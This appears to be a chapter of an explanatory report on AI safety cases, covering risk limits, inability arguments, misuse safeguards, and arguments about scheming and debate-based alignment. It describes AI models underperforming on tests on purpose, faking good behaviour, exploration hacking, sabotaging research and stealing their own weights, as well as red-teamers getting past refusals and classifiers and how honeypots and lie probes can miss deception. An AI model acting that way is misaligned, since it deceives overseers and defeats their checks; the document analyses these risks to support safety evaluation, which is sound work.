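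The large-accident figure is therefore the better starting point for AI. Later HSE guidance extends it to other death tolls by lowering the permitted frequency in proportion as the number of deaths rises, as Stanley and colleagues explain. On that scale, an accident that kills 1,000 people is intolerable if its frequency is above 1 in 100,000 a year. The same guidance sets the broadly acceptable level a hundred times lower, at 1 in 10 million a year, which is also the limit that Buhl and colleagues use in their sketch of an AI safety case.

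That agreement shouldn't reassure anyone much, because there is no standard number for AI to adopt. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million per year to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and the country. The 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues gave as an example is 10,000 times the figure in Buhl's sketch, though the two measure slightly different things.

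### Whether to use probabilities for AI

Koessler and colleagues still think developers should set probability limits. These limits apply to the harm itself, whereas a capability threshold may apply to an ability that turns out to be harmless. They also let a company compare different dangers in the same units, so that it doesn't, for example, guard against cyberattacks far more strictly than against equally serious biological attacks. And a company that sets its limit in advance will find it harder to decide later that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

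Koessler and colleagues' main argument against a firm limit on risk is that nobody can estimate the risks well. Accident data are scarce, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack. A firm limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps of a scenario, which would make the final figure harder to manipulate.

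They recommend a compromise in which companies set probability limits, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the thresholds when deciding about a model. This still depends on the weak estimate, only at an earlier stage. If a company is wrong by a factor of 100 about how much a given ability raises the risk, it will put its threshold in the wrong place. But the company would at least make the estimate before a finished model is waiting for release, and outsiders would have some reasoning to criticize.

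Touzet and colleagues would give probabilities a larger role. In one arrangement they describe, developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits fixed in advance. At least one company is far from this approach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives its framework a score of 3% for setting a risk tolerance, because the framework names outcomes to avoid but no maximum risk that the company would accept.

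### Sharing out a limit

A risk limit is of little use unless it specifies what it covers. Koessler and colleagues describe how American rocket launches once had three separate limits of 30 in a million, one each for debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced them with a single combined limit of 1 in 10,000, which is about the sum of the three.

For AI, a risk limit has to cover several developers as well as several harms. Suppose a government will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an AI catastrophe and is worried about four kinds: biological attacks, chemical attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. An equal split gives each kind a limit of 1 in 40,000. If ten developers share the limit equally, each has 1 in 100,000 in total, or 1 in 400,000 for each kind. A developer with several models would have to divide its share again, and every developer's share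 would shrink if an eleventh joined.

If each of the ten companies adopts 1 in 10,000 as its own limit, all of them could comply and the combined risk could still be about 1 in 1,000, ten times what the government accepted. Measuring only added risk could hide the problem altogether. If two models would be equally useful to an attacker, each developer can argue that its own model adds no risk because the attacker would have used the other one.

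A company cannot establish by itself that its share of the risk is acceptable, because that depends on how many other developers there are and what they release. Someone has to set the total acceptable risk and divide it among developers, and Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice. Until a regulator does so, even a careful claim may allow far too much risk. The hypothetical developer that allowed itself a risk of 1 in 40,000 for biological attacks could use up the entire allowance for that harm, leaving nothing for the other nine developers.

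## Building an argument that a model is not capable enough to do harm

The simplest way to defend a top claim is to argue that the model could not cause the harm even if someone removed every safeguard. This is called an inability argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets one out for cyberattacks, as a template for developers to fill in. It focuses on cyberattacks partly because researchers already understood fairly well how they cause harm. Developers at the time relied largely on inability arguments but often left them implicit, so readers had to work out for themselves why a low score on a hacking test meant that a model was safe.

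### Drawing the argument

Goemans and colleagues use claims, arguments, evidence (CAE), a notation for the parts shown in the treehouse example. Claims near the top tend to be broad, and the author breaks them down until each is specific enough for evidence to settle.

The template relies mainly on two kinds of argument. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, so that "no unacceptable cyber risk" becomes a separate claim for each kind of attack. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar that is easier to check, as when the parent tested the treehouse with sandbags instead of children. Decomposition also needs a side-claim that the parts cover everything, and substitution needs one that the two things are alike in the ways that matter.

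Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) serves the same purpose with six elements and two kinds of arrow, one for support and one for context. Goemans and colleagues preferred CAE because newcomers find it easier to read. GSN is common in defence, and Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case that used it.

| Function | CAE | GSN | Invented example |
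|---|---|---|---|
| State what has to be true | Claim | Goal | The model cannot make a data analyst as good at hacking as a junior security professional |
| Explain why lower statements establish a higher one | Argument | Strategy | Argue from scores on practice exercises |
| Point to the facts | Evidence | Solution | The test report and transcripts |
| Fix the setting | Wording of the claim | Context | Version 3.2, with web search and code execution on |
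| State what the author takes for granted | Side-claim | Assumption | The exercises need the same skills as a real attack |
| Defend a choice | Side-claim | Justification | Testing on live systems would be illegal |

GSN also has a mark for a goal that the author has not yet developed, so an unfinished branch looks unfinished. Some drafting errors are easy to make in either notation:

- **Writing a topic instead of a claim.** "Cyber evaluations" cannot be true or false. "Analysts using the model solve fewer exercises than junior professionals" can.
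- **Writing a conclusion where the evidence should be.** "Testing shows that the model is safe" is itself a claim, and the evidence is the test report.
- **Leaving out the side-claim.** A developer that splits cyber risk into phishing, malware and break-ins also has to claim that it has missed nothing important, and that three acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one.
- **Offering refusal as inability.** A model that declines to write malware may still know how. Evidence that it refuses belongs in a safeguards argument.

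### From the top claim to a test

Goemans and colleagues start from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable risk of any kind. They avoid a numerical limit because they think nobody can yet evaluate AI risks reliably against one. A developer whose top claim is that the risk is "less than 1 in 40,000" would have to add its own argument connecting test scores to that number.

The developer first divides the risk into domains, such as cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It then has to show that it has not missed a major domain and that the combined risk is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues leave this second step out of their template and expect developers to rely on outside assessors for it, including governments.

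The developer next divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Goemans and colleagues offer no evidence that this division is complete, because they regard the two as logical opposites, but their definitions leave a gap. A conventional attack uses techniques that are well understood and already in use, while a novel attack uses currently unknown methods. A technique that researchers have published but no criminal has tried fits neither definition. The developer could define "novel" as "not conventional", but the published technique would then fall under the part of the argument that involves no capability tests.

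For novel attacks, the developer instead supplies evidence that it monitors for them, that it will revise the safety case if one appears, and that it can take the model offline quickly. Goemans and colleagues name two defeaters: an attack may do its damage before anyone can respond, and a company has strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, who wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the AI model cannot make this person as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice", who might have one to three years of professional experience. The developer has to examine at least the easiest ways of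 causing serious harm, assuming that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This is plausible for human attackers, but a model may succeed at tasks people find hard even if it fails at ones they find easy. The list of risk models may also be incomplete because governments keep some attack methods secret.

A developer can't test its model by letting it attack a real power station, so it uses proxy tasks, whose results should predict whether the model could carry out a real attack. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, which require finding a piece of text hidden in a target system. One set tests whether the model can find flaws, and another tests whether it can exploit them.

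In a hypothetical test of 40 exercises, analysts with only a search engine solve 6 on average, other analysts with the model's help solve 13, and apprentices solve 20. The model has more than doubled the analysts' score, but the developer can still claim that it does not turn a non-expert into an apprentice. The template counts help as "uplift" only if it raises people to the next tier. Help that let one analyst attack ten times as many targets would not count either, though Goemans and colleagues recommend further work on the scale and frequency of attacks.

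### From the test score to real attacks

A score of 13 out of 40 supports the claim about real infrastructure only if all of these assumptions hold:

1. The testers ran and marked the exercises correctly. An independent reviewer can check this fairly easily.
2. The tests brought out the model's full ability. The testers may have made too little effort, or the model may have underperformed on purpose. Goemans and colleagues thought the second very unlikely for the models of 2024, but a developer can't carry that judgement over to a later model.
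3. No other way of using the model works better. An analyst who builds an automated agent around the model may achieve more than one who asks it questions, so the developer has to test both.
4. The people in the study performed as real attackers would. Volunteers may be less determined than criminals, in which case 13 is too low.
5. The exercises predict success against real systems. A developer that wants to release its model has a reason to choose exercises the model fails, and skills that look weak when tested separately may be more dangerous in combination.
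6. The developer has not overlooked an easier route to serious harm.

If a reviewer were 90% sure of each of the six assumptions, and the assumptions were independent, she would be only 53% sure that all six held. The score would then support the claim much less than it appears to, though this would not show that the model is dangerous. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true once the developer has supported it, and suggest adding probabilities in future work.

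They also recommend cautious thresholds, so that a model that is somewhat more capable in practice than in the tests still isn't dangerous. If the invented developer had set its limit at 10 exercises instead of 20, the model would have failed and the developer would have needed a different kind of argument.

### The criticism from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues object to how the template treats novel attacks. They quote its claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", which has evidence directly beneath it and no argument in between.

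Trying to write the missing argument reveals a substantive mistake. The evidence shows that the developer will notice a new kind of attack and respond to it, which cannot establish that there is no risk of one. At most it supports the weaker claim that the developer would stop a novel attack before the harm became unacceptable, and even that requires evidence about how fast attackers and staff can each move. The weaker claim also isn't an inability argument, because it allows that the model may be capable of novel attacks. Part of this inability template therefore depends on the developer's emergency plan.

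Putting evidence directly under a claim is sometimes fine. If the claim is only that the analysts solved 13 exercises, the test report is enough to establish it. Feakins and colleagues also put evidence directly under the lowest goals in their own example. An argument is needed when the claim goes further than the evidence.

Their broader complaint, about arguing from tests shortly before release, only partly fits the cyber template. Goemans and colleagues limited the template to the deployment decision but included monitoring and revision afterwards, so the complaint applies mainly to the period before release. Evidence from that period could strengthen an inability argument considerably. Feakins and colleagues mention changes to training that limit a model's CBRN capabilities. If a developer had filtered dangerous material out of the training data, a reviewer would have a reason to expect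 the model to fail the relevant tests, in addition to the results showing that it did. Without such a reason, the model may have failed only because the testers prompted it poorly.

Feakins and colleagues also find too little hazard management in this literature. Safety engineers track hazards in a hazard log and manage them until the system goes out of service. Without this work, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development.

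One sketch of how this might look for CBRN risks starts with a model that has picked up dangerous knowledge from its training data. The developer can't remove all of that knowledge because the data are too extensive, so it uses human feedback to train the model not to give harmful answers. This method is imperfect, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, in which the model learns to reason about safety rules before it answers. Training on human feedback can also make a model more sycophantic, and the risk owner has to decide whether to accept that new risk.

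### An alternative in GSN

Feakins and colleagues also draw a safety case in GSN. Its top goal is that the AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Below this they place two of many possible hazardous events, CBRN capabilities and deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. For each event, they argue that the developer has controls in place during development, at deployment and afterwards. Each control has its own goal, supported by evidence from published safety research.

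An author who follows this layout is less likely to forget about training. But the layout can't replace the cyber template, because a developer uses it to argue that a hazard is under control, not that the model lacks an ability. That argument suits a capable model better than a weak one. Published research can show that a type of control is promising, but a developer would still need results from its own model. The top goal also gives no probability or time period, so a reviewer would find it hard to test. Feakins and colleagues offer the case study as an illustration to build on, and it is more useful as a checklist of stages than as a finished argument.

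### Do newer templates avoid these problems?

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies before designing their own CAE templates. They found that authors often claimed a system was "no worse than" some baseline without establishing that the baseline was itself safe. Many authors also failed to say how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence was. At most 10% of the studies linked claims to monitoring and governance after release, which supports the complaint that the field neglects what happens after a model is released. Authors who use the new templates must declare any baselines and thresholds, the quality of their evidence, and the events that will trigger a new review.

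Feakins and colleagues' complaint about missing arguments applies much less to this approach, because Lee and colleagues define an argument as what connects evidence to a claim and list several types to choose from. The complaint about hazard management still partly applies. Lee and colleagues think nobody can list every hazard of an AI system before it operates, since developers discover many abilities only after training. They propose patterns for safety cases that change as developers discover these abilities and update their systems. They are probably right that a complete list is impossible, but a developer can still keep an incomplete one and record how it handled each hazard.

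Some of Lee and colleagues' short examples contain errors that a template should prevent. In one, a developer claims that its system is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used" because safety training makes it refuse harmful requests in tests. Further training might remove those refusals, so they don't show that the system is incapable of harm. Another example infers that a new model is safe because it matches ChatGPT and Gemini on safety benchmarks, although Lee and colleagues criticize this kind of unexamined baseline elsewhere. Their main case study covers software for evaluating government tenders, so it doesn't show whether the templates work for dangerous capabilities.

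*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Balanced, Integrated and Grounded" argument a year before the critique appeared. Ibrahim Habli co-wrote both papers. John McDermid, who also co-wrote the BIG paper, is one of the safety specialists whose views Haddon-Cave endorsed after the Nimrod accident. The proposal therefore comes from the same tradition as the critique, and any agreement between the two papers is not independent support for the criticism.

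### Where inability arguments still work

The early sketch by Buhl and colleagues was an inability argument that covered several dangerous capabilities at once. As models improve, this argument stops holding in one domain after another. A developer might still be able to argue that its model cannot help with biological weapons after it can no longer argue the same about cyberattacks. Its safety case would then need an inability argument for biological weapons and a safeguards argument for cyberattacks.

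Feakins and colleagues mention model releases that trigger new security levels, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. They also describe developers presenting evidence that a model "will not output" CBRN-relevant content. This evidence concerns the model's behaviour and safeguards, and doesn't show whether the model has the knowledge. A developer may also move a model to a higher level as a precaution because the developer can no longer rule out a dangerous ability. In that case, the developer can no longer argue that the model lacks that ability, because the argument needs positive evidence that the ability is absent.

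A developer that has already treated help for data analysts as unacceptable can't save its safety case by switching to a stronger attacker and arguing that the model helps analysts but adds nothing for experts. The developer can reasonably replace its exercises if they turn out to predict real attacks badly, but a reviewer should be suspicious if the developer discovers this only after the model has passed them.

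Inability arguments matter most when a developer releases a model's weights, because the developer can no longer rely on its safeguards or on the emergency plan in the cyber template. But the developer would have to show that the model will be unable to do harm even after other people have spent years training it further and giving it better tools.

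## Building an argument for a model that is capable of harm

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can still make a safety case after the model starts to pass tests for dangerous abilities. It can argue that its safeguards will keep dangerous help away from people who would misuse it, or that the model will not cause harm of its own accord. Either argument is harder to support than one based on the model failing those tests, because it depends on how users, staff and the model will behave after release.

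### Four kinds of argument

The arguments that Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through as models improve fall into four types, and much of the later research uses some version of their list:

- Inability: the model is not able to cause a catastrophe, which is enough for as long as it fails the relevant tests.
- Control: measures around the model would prevent a catastrophe even if the model or its users did their best to cause one, which a developer has to show once the model has the ability to do serious harm.
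- Trustworthiness: the model could cause a catastrophe but will reliably behave as its developer intends. A developer needs this argument when the model becomes so capable that outside restrictions no longer convince anyone.
- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the model to be safe. A developer would need this only if AI systems became too complex for people to assess.

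To argue that a model is trustworthy, the developer tests it in many different situations and then argues that it will behave the same way in use. Clymer and colleagues give two reasons why it might not. One is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of the test and those of real use. For example, millions of users may search harder for weaknesses than the testers did. The other is a "black swan", a rare input that makes the model misbehave catastrophically. If one request in ten million has this effect, a test of 100,000 requests has about a 1% chance of including one, but a service that handles 100 million requests a day will receive about ten of them daily.

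Deference to AI advisers has the same problems, because the developer first has to show that the advisers are trustworthy. If nobody can show this for any powerful model, the developer has no adviser to defer to. Clymer and colleagues also rated sixteen example arguments on how soon a developer could use them, how much confidence they could give, and how well they would work for very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

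Other writers use the labels differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls a misuse case that relies on safeguards a "control safety case". But a safeguards argument usually draws on two of the four types, because refusal training changes the model's behavior and a filter that blocks its answers is a measure around the model. Lee and colleagues instead classify arguments by their reasoning, as demonstrative, comparative, causal, risk-based or normative. Two inability arguments could belong to different types under that scheme.

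### A safeguards case for misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safeguards argument for a hypothetical AI assistant. Tests have shown that, without safeguards, the assistant would give meaningful help with some large-scale harm. The developer's top-level claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant doesn't raise the expected harm above a threshold. The developer could measure that harm in deaths or money.

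The threat model covers a novice who works alone, with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An "attempt" means that this person spends more than two weeks trying to cause the harm by one particular route. The developer also has to claim that helping such novices along that route is the only way the assistant could raise the risk above the threshold. If the assistant would be just as useful to a well-funded group, this sub-claim is false, and the rest of the case can't make up for it.

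The assistant has several safeguards. The developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests, and automated classifiers check both the requests and the answers. The developer bans users who keep making suspicious requests, and checks identities so that banned users can't easily open new accounts. It also pays people to report weaknesses, and updates the assistant and the classifiers every 24 hours to fix known weaknesses.

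To find out how well the safeguards work, the developer first asks experts to write a set of requests that represents the route to harm. Red-team testers then try to get useful answers to them from the assistant. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards) and records how long the tester needed. For each tester, the developer then plots a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent.

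Banning testers would slow the work down and make the results erratic, so in the main test the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their record. A second team estimates how much time to add by trying to get round the identity checks. The testers must be at least as capable and well equipped as the novices they stand in for. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying the testers large sums for success and making sure they hold no shares in the company.

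The developer then uses an "uplift model" to turn this effort into expected harm. Experts estimate how many attempts people make each year, how long they are willing to spend, how much damage a successful attempt would do, and how likely an attempt is to succeed without the assistant. The developer uses its capability tests to estimate how much an assistant without safeguards would raise the chance of success, and the red team's results to estimate how much of that increase the safeguards remove.

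Suppose an attacker needs answers to 60 requests and would make three a day. With an unprotected assistant, this takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 40 days, the attacker has to work for 60 days to reach the same chance of success, and some people will give up before then. In symbols, the added harm per year is

> U = a × D × ∫ [p₁(t) − p₀(t)] f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage from a success. The chance of success after spending time t is p₁(t) with the safeguarded assistant and p₀(t) without any assistant, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. (In the paper, the formula for the baseline contains the curve for the unprotected assistant. This looks like a misprint, because the text defines the baseline as a world without the assistant.)

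Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the model's assumptions are false, but think developers can make all of them conservative. For example, the model assumes a fixed number of attempts a year. If the assistant led more people to make attempts, the estimate would be too low unless the experts had allowed for the increase.

### An invented calculation

A simpler version of the uplift model, without the time curves, shows how the inputs affect the answer. All the numbers are invented. Suppose people the assistant could help make 20 attempts a year, 5% of them get past the safeguards, and the assistant's help adds 1 percentage point to the chance of success. The expected number of extra events is 20 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year, or one every hundred years. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, the risk is 100 times too high. If each event kills 1,000 people, the assistant adds ten expected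 deaths a year.

| Change to the inputs | Expected extra events a year | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 100 |
| 10 attempts instead of 20 | 0.005 | 50 |
| Added chance of success 0.1% instead of 1% | 0.001 | 10 |
| Added chance of success 10% instead of 1% | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.05% get past the safeguards instead of 5% | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Everyone gets past the safeguards | 0.2 | 2,000 |

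The inputs are multiplied together, so a tenfold change in any of them changes the result tenfold, but some are likely to be more wrong than others. A developer might misjudge the number of attempts by a factor of ten. Its estimate of the added chance of success could easily be further off, because nobody can run a realistic experiment to measure it and experts may disagree by a factor of 100. Before release, the added chance of success is probably the input to worry about most, since the developer can at least test how often people get past the safeguards.

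After release, the safeguards matter most because they can fail suddenly. Suppose they let through only 1 attempt in 2,000, which just meets the limit. Then someone publishes a way around them, and for one month of the year they stop no attempts. The expected number of events for the year rises to about 0.017, roughly 170 times the limit, even though the safeguards still let through only 1 attempt in 2,000 during the other eleven months.

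That figure overstates the risk from short failures. The simple calculation treats each attempt as instantaneous, but a novice who needs several months of help gets only part of it if the developer fixes the problem within a month. A safeguards case must therefore also compare the developer's response time with the time an attacker needs to make use of the help.

### Responding to new weaknesses

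The hypothetical developer follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps the red team working after release and lets them look for weaknesses that other people have found. If the red team finds that the risk is heading above the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues chose the month arbitrarily, but they show how a developer could check whether it is short enough. In a simulation with example inputs, the safeguards suddenly fail completely and the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so the developer in the example has time to act. This result assumes that news of the weakness doesn't lead to more attempts, which seems optimistic. The method also fails for any harm that a person could cause within days of getting the help, which the paper leaves as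 an open problem.

There is little evidence that the developer would respond within a month. The outline of the safety case cites only the developer's own policies, which show what it intends to do. The paper does recommend practising the response before release, and a record of those drills would be more convincing. Feakins and colleagues read an AISI paper as treating arguments about organizational culture as relevant only to less capable systems, and they suggest that a safe organization probably matters more for a more capable system. They seem right here, because the case for a dangerous model depends on staff noticing a problem and being willing to take a product offline.

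Much of the remaining evidence is expert judgement about whether the requests are representative, whether the inputs to the uplift model are cautious enough, and whether its assumptions hold. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that a developer who makes every estimate cautious may end up "crying wolf". The outline also states that nobody outside the company seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards, which a reviewer might doubt for a model whose weights are worth stealing.

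The case also depends on the model behaving in tests as it will in use. Clymer and colleagues gave two reasons for dismissing the possibility that a model might fake good behaviour. Such a model would be unlikely to have goals that involve helping novices cause harm, and the models of 2025 did not seem able to fake well enough to survive safety testing. The first reason doesn't apply to harm that the model itself causes, and the second may not hold for later models.

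### Arguments about scheming

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, discuss how a developer might deal with that worry. They divide the risk from scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend, into three factors:

> P(harm from scheming) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will, if it can) × P(it causes unacceptable harm, if it does)

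Multiplying invented values of 50%, 10% and 2% gives an overall probability of 0.1%. Balesni and colleagues think real estimates would very probably be badly calibrated, and use the formula mainly to organize the arguments. A developer can support a low overall probability by arguing that any one factor is small.

For the first factor, the developer would argue that the model can't reason well enough about its situation to scheme. A model that can do so only in text that people read is easier to deal with than one that disguises the reasoning or does it entirely in its internal computations. For the third factor, the developer would argue that even a scheming model couldn't cause unacceptable harm, because it lacks the skills or because safeguards would stop it. Only the second factor concerns what the model is inclined to do, and Balesni and colleagues allow arguments about it only as additional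 support.

One example is an imaginary agent that prepares training data for other AI models inside a company and might corrupt the data, which would influence those models. In this scenario, tests show that the agent can reason about scheming, and it succeeds about half the time when testers tell it to corrupt the data in a simulation. The safety case can't argue that the agent is unable to scheme or unable to cause harm, so it has to rely on the safeguards around the agent.

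The developer adds some evidence that the agent wouldn't try to cause harm. It puts the agent in 1,000 "honeypots", staged situations where a misaligned model would have a strong reason to misbehave, and the agent acts safely in 99.9% of them. But a scheming model might behave well because it recognizes the test or thinks the opportunity isn't worth the risk of getting caught. It might also misbehave only very rarely. If it took 1 opportunity in 10,000, it would have about a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 honeypots, but would misbehave about 100 times if it met a million opportunities in use.

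A developer could also base its argument on how it trained the model. Researchers would look for features of training that tend to produce signs of scheming, perhaps in weaker models where the signs are easier to see, and the developer would avoid those features. The argument assumes that the researchers have looked at most of the relevant features and that their results carry over to the stronger model.

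Balesni and colleagues outline a safety case but omit the evidence for its sub-claims, and they say that finding this evidence is in many cases an open research problem. They avoid concentrating on public release, which safety engineers consider a fault in other AI safety cases. Their case also has to cover training, testing and internal use, because a scheming model could sabotage research or tamper with its successor while only the company's staff were using it.

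### An alignment case based on debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) argue directly about what the model is inclined to do. They describe their sketch as the first detailed one to focus on trustworthiness, which they call alignment. The sketch relies mainly on theory about training for its evidence, whereas earlier sketches relied on test results.

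The sketch deals with an AI system whose work is too difficult for people to judge reliably. If people reward answers that merely look right, training may teach the system to produce convincing mistakes. In debate training, two AI systems argue about an answer, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards it. This is meant to make each debater expose the other's errors, so that honest answers win.

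The imagined system is an agent that does AI research inside a company. It works in a data centre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger is sabotage, such as false results in the paper. The safety case has four premises:

1. Training has taught the debaters to play the game well. More precisely, they are close to a global equilibrium, where neither could gain much by changing its strategy.
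2. Debaters who play this well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a set limit during use, because the company goes on training the agent on its real work.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The main threat to the first premise is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training doesn't reinforce it. For example, it might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning it. The developer needs evidence that the model isn't doing this, but Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get robust evidence of this kind, which they call a major gap.

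The second premise compares the debate with an impossibly large process, in which judges consider every argument and every reply to it. A real debate follows only one line of argument, but skilled debaters should choose the line that matters, much as one game of Go between strong players gives some evidence about which moves were best. The comparison fails if a debater can win with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can find in a reasonable time. Buhl and colleagues hope to solve this problem with a newer form of debate, which requires that slight changes in the input probabilities not change the result. They leave the evidence for that condition blank.

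Even the impossibly large process would give wrong answers if the judges made systematic mistakes. Random errors should cancel out over many debates, but a shared bias would not. In experiments, debate has helped judges when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but so far not when the debaters had little or no such advantage.

The third and fourth premises work only if the agent would need many bad actions to cause serious harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, at most 1% of them are errors, and successful sabotage would need a combination of 50 errors. The agent makes at most about ten errors per run, and the reset prevents it from building on them in the next. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every error is as harmful as it could be. But if the agent could pass information between runs, it might accumulate the 50 errors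 over five runs. And if a single action could cause a disaster, even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would be too high.

Buhl and colleagues say that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". They also acknowledge that people could reasonably classify it as an argument about control, alignment or both, since it limits how often the agent can do wrong and then relies on the setting to make those wrongs tolerable. Researchers can still use the sketch to see which missing results would matter most, but it can't yet support a decision to use a dangerous model.

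### Starting from the routes to harm

Writing a safety case for a real model has since raised doubts about organizing safety cases by type of argument. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, describes how Anthropic prepared a risk report on Claude Opus 4. The company had been interested in making three largely independent arguments, about capability, alignment and control, so that the case could still hold if one failed.

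None of the three arguments was strong enough. The model could do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody was monitoring it, so the capability argument was dubious. The alignment argument almost worked. Bowman was fairly convinced that the model had no hidden malign intentions, but could not rule out that an unusual context might occasionally make it depart from its normal behaviour. Neither Anthropic nor its competitors had all the infrastructure needed for a compelling control argument.

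The team instead listed nine representative routes to catastrophic harm, such as the model tampering with safety experiments or stealing its own weights. It collected a few dozen smaller claims about the model and the company's defences, then explained for each route how the relevant claims kept the risk low. This lets a developer use partial evidence where it is strongest, but the argument depends on the nine routes being representative. The team kept revising the list until it felt reasonably confident that ruling out those routes ruled out sabotage more broadly. A reviewer still has to examine that judgement.

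*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reaches a similar view from safety engineering. It describes as surprising the scheming inability argument's lack of a breakdown by hazard, which engineers would normally include. The paper's own example, a case for "RobotCorp", includes this breakdown, assumes that the AI is misaligned, and explicitly makes no alignment argument. Other researchers have focused on a single route to harm. For example, *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) proposes a safety case framework for models that manipulate people.

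Companies have not made alignment their main argument either. In 2026, OpenAI began asking for structured safety documentation during training, but its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies heavily on security and isolation during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

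Examining the routes one at a time can also uncover ordinary faults, as it did for offshore operators. While preparing its report, Anthropic noticed a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking. According to Bowman, two or three of the nine arguments depended on it.

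## Judging the evidence and stating confidence

A reviewer has to judge how well each piece of evidence supports its own claim, and then how much confidence the pieces justify together. Some of Anthropic's nine arguments shared a weakness, so anyone who counted them as separate reasons for confidence would have been too confident.

Evidence strongly supports a claim if it would be unlikely to turn up were the claim false. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), a report on their method for assessing assurance cases, uses a measure that compares how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false.

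Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can hack, and the model then fails a set of hacking exercises. A model without the ability would fail 95% of the time. If the testers wrote poor prompts, a model with the ability might fail half the time, and the reviewer should be only 66% sure that this model lacks it. If the testers worked hard enough that a capable model would fail only 5% of the time, she should be 95% sure. A test report that gives only the score therefore leaves out much of what she needs to know about how the test was run.

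### What each kind of evidence can support

| Evidence | What it establishes directly | What the author must then argue | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | The model's score on a fixed set of tasks | The score predicts success at the real task | The tasks differ from the real one, or the testers did not bring out the model's full ability |
| Expert red-teaming | What skilled people could make the model do in a given time | Real attackers are no more skilled, numerous or patient | Attackers together spend far more time |
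| Human uplift trials | How much better people did with the model than without it | The participants and the model resemble the ones that matter | Too few participants to detect a dangerous effect |
| Incident data | How often people noticed and reported harm | Future use will resemble past use | Rare, slow or hidden harms leave no record |
| Interpretability | What researchers found in the model's internal computations | The finding predicts how the model will behave | The method misses what nobody thought to look for |
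| Process evidence | What the developer's staff did | Doing it made harm less likely | Staff completed the steps but did them badly |

Red-teaming is much better at disproving safety than at proving it. If one red-teamer gets a model to write working malware, the claim that nobody can do so is false. If twenty red-teamers fail for 100 hours each, the developer has learned that 2,000 hours of skilled effort were not enough. But if a service has a million users and each spends one minute trying, their attempts add up to more than 16,000 hours.

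Incident data is useful for measuring harms that are common and visible, such as fraud. A year without a biological attack is weak evidence that a model is safe, because such attacks were already rare and can take years to prepare.

Interpretability might eventually support claims that no behavioural test can settle. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal computations, to detect when the model is lying. They may have to train it on lies they told the model to produce, and other lies may involve different computations. An alarm is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of one is little evidence of honesty until someone has shown that the probe detects the kind of deception at issue.

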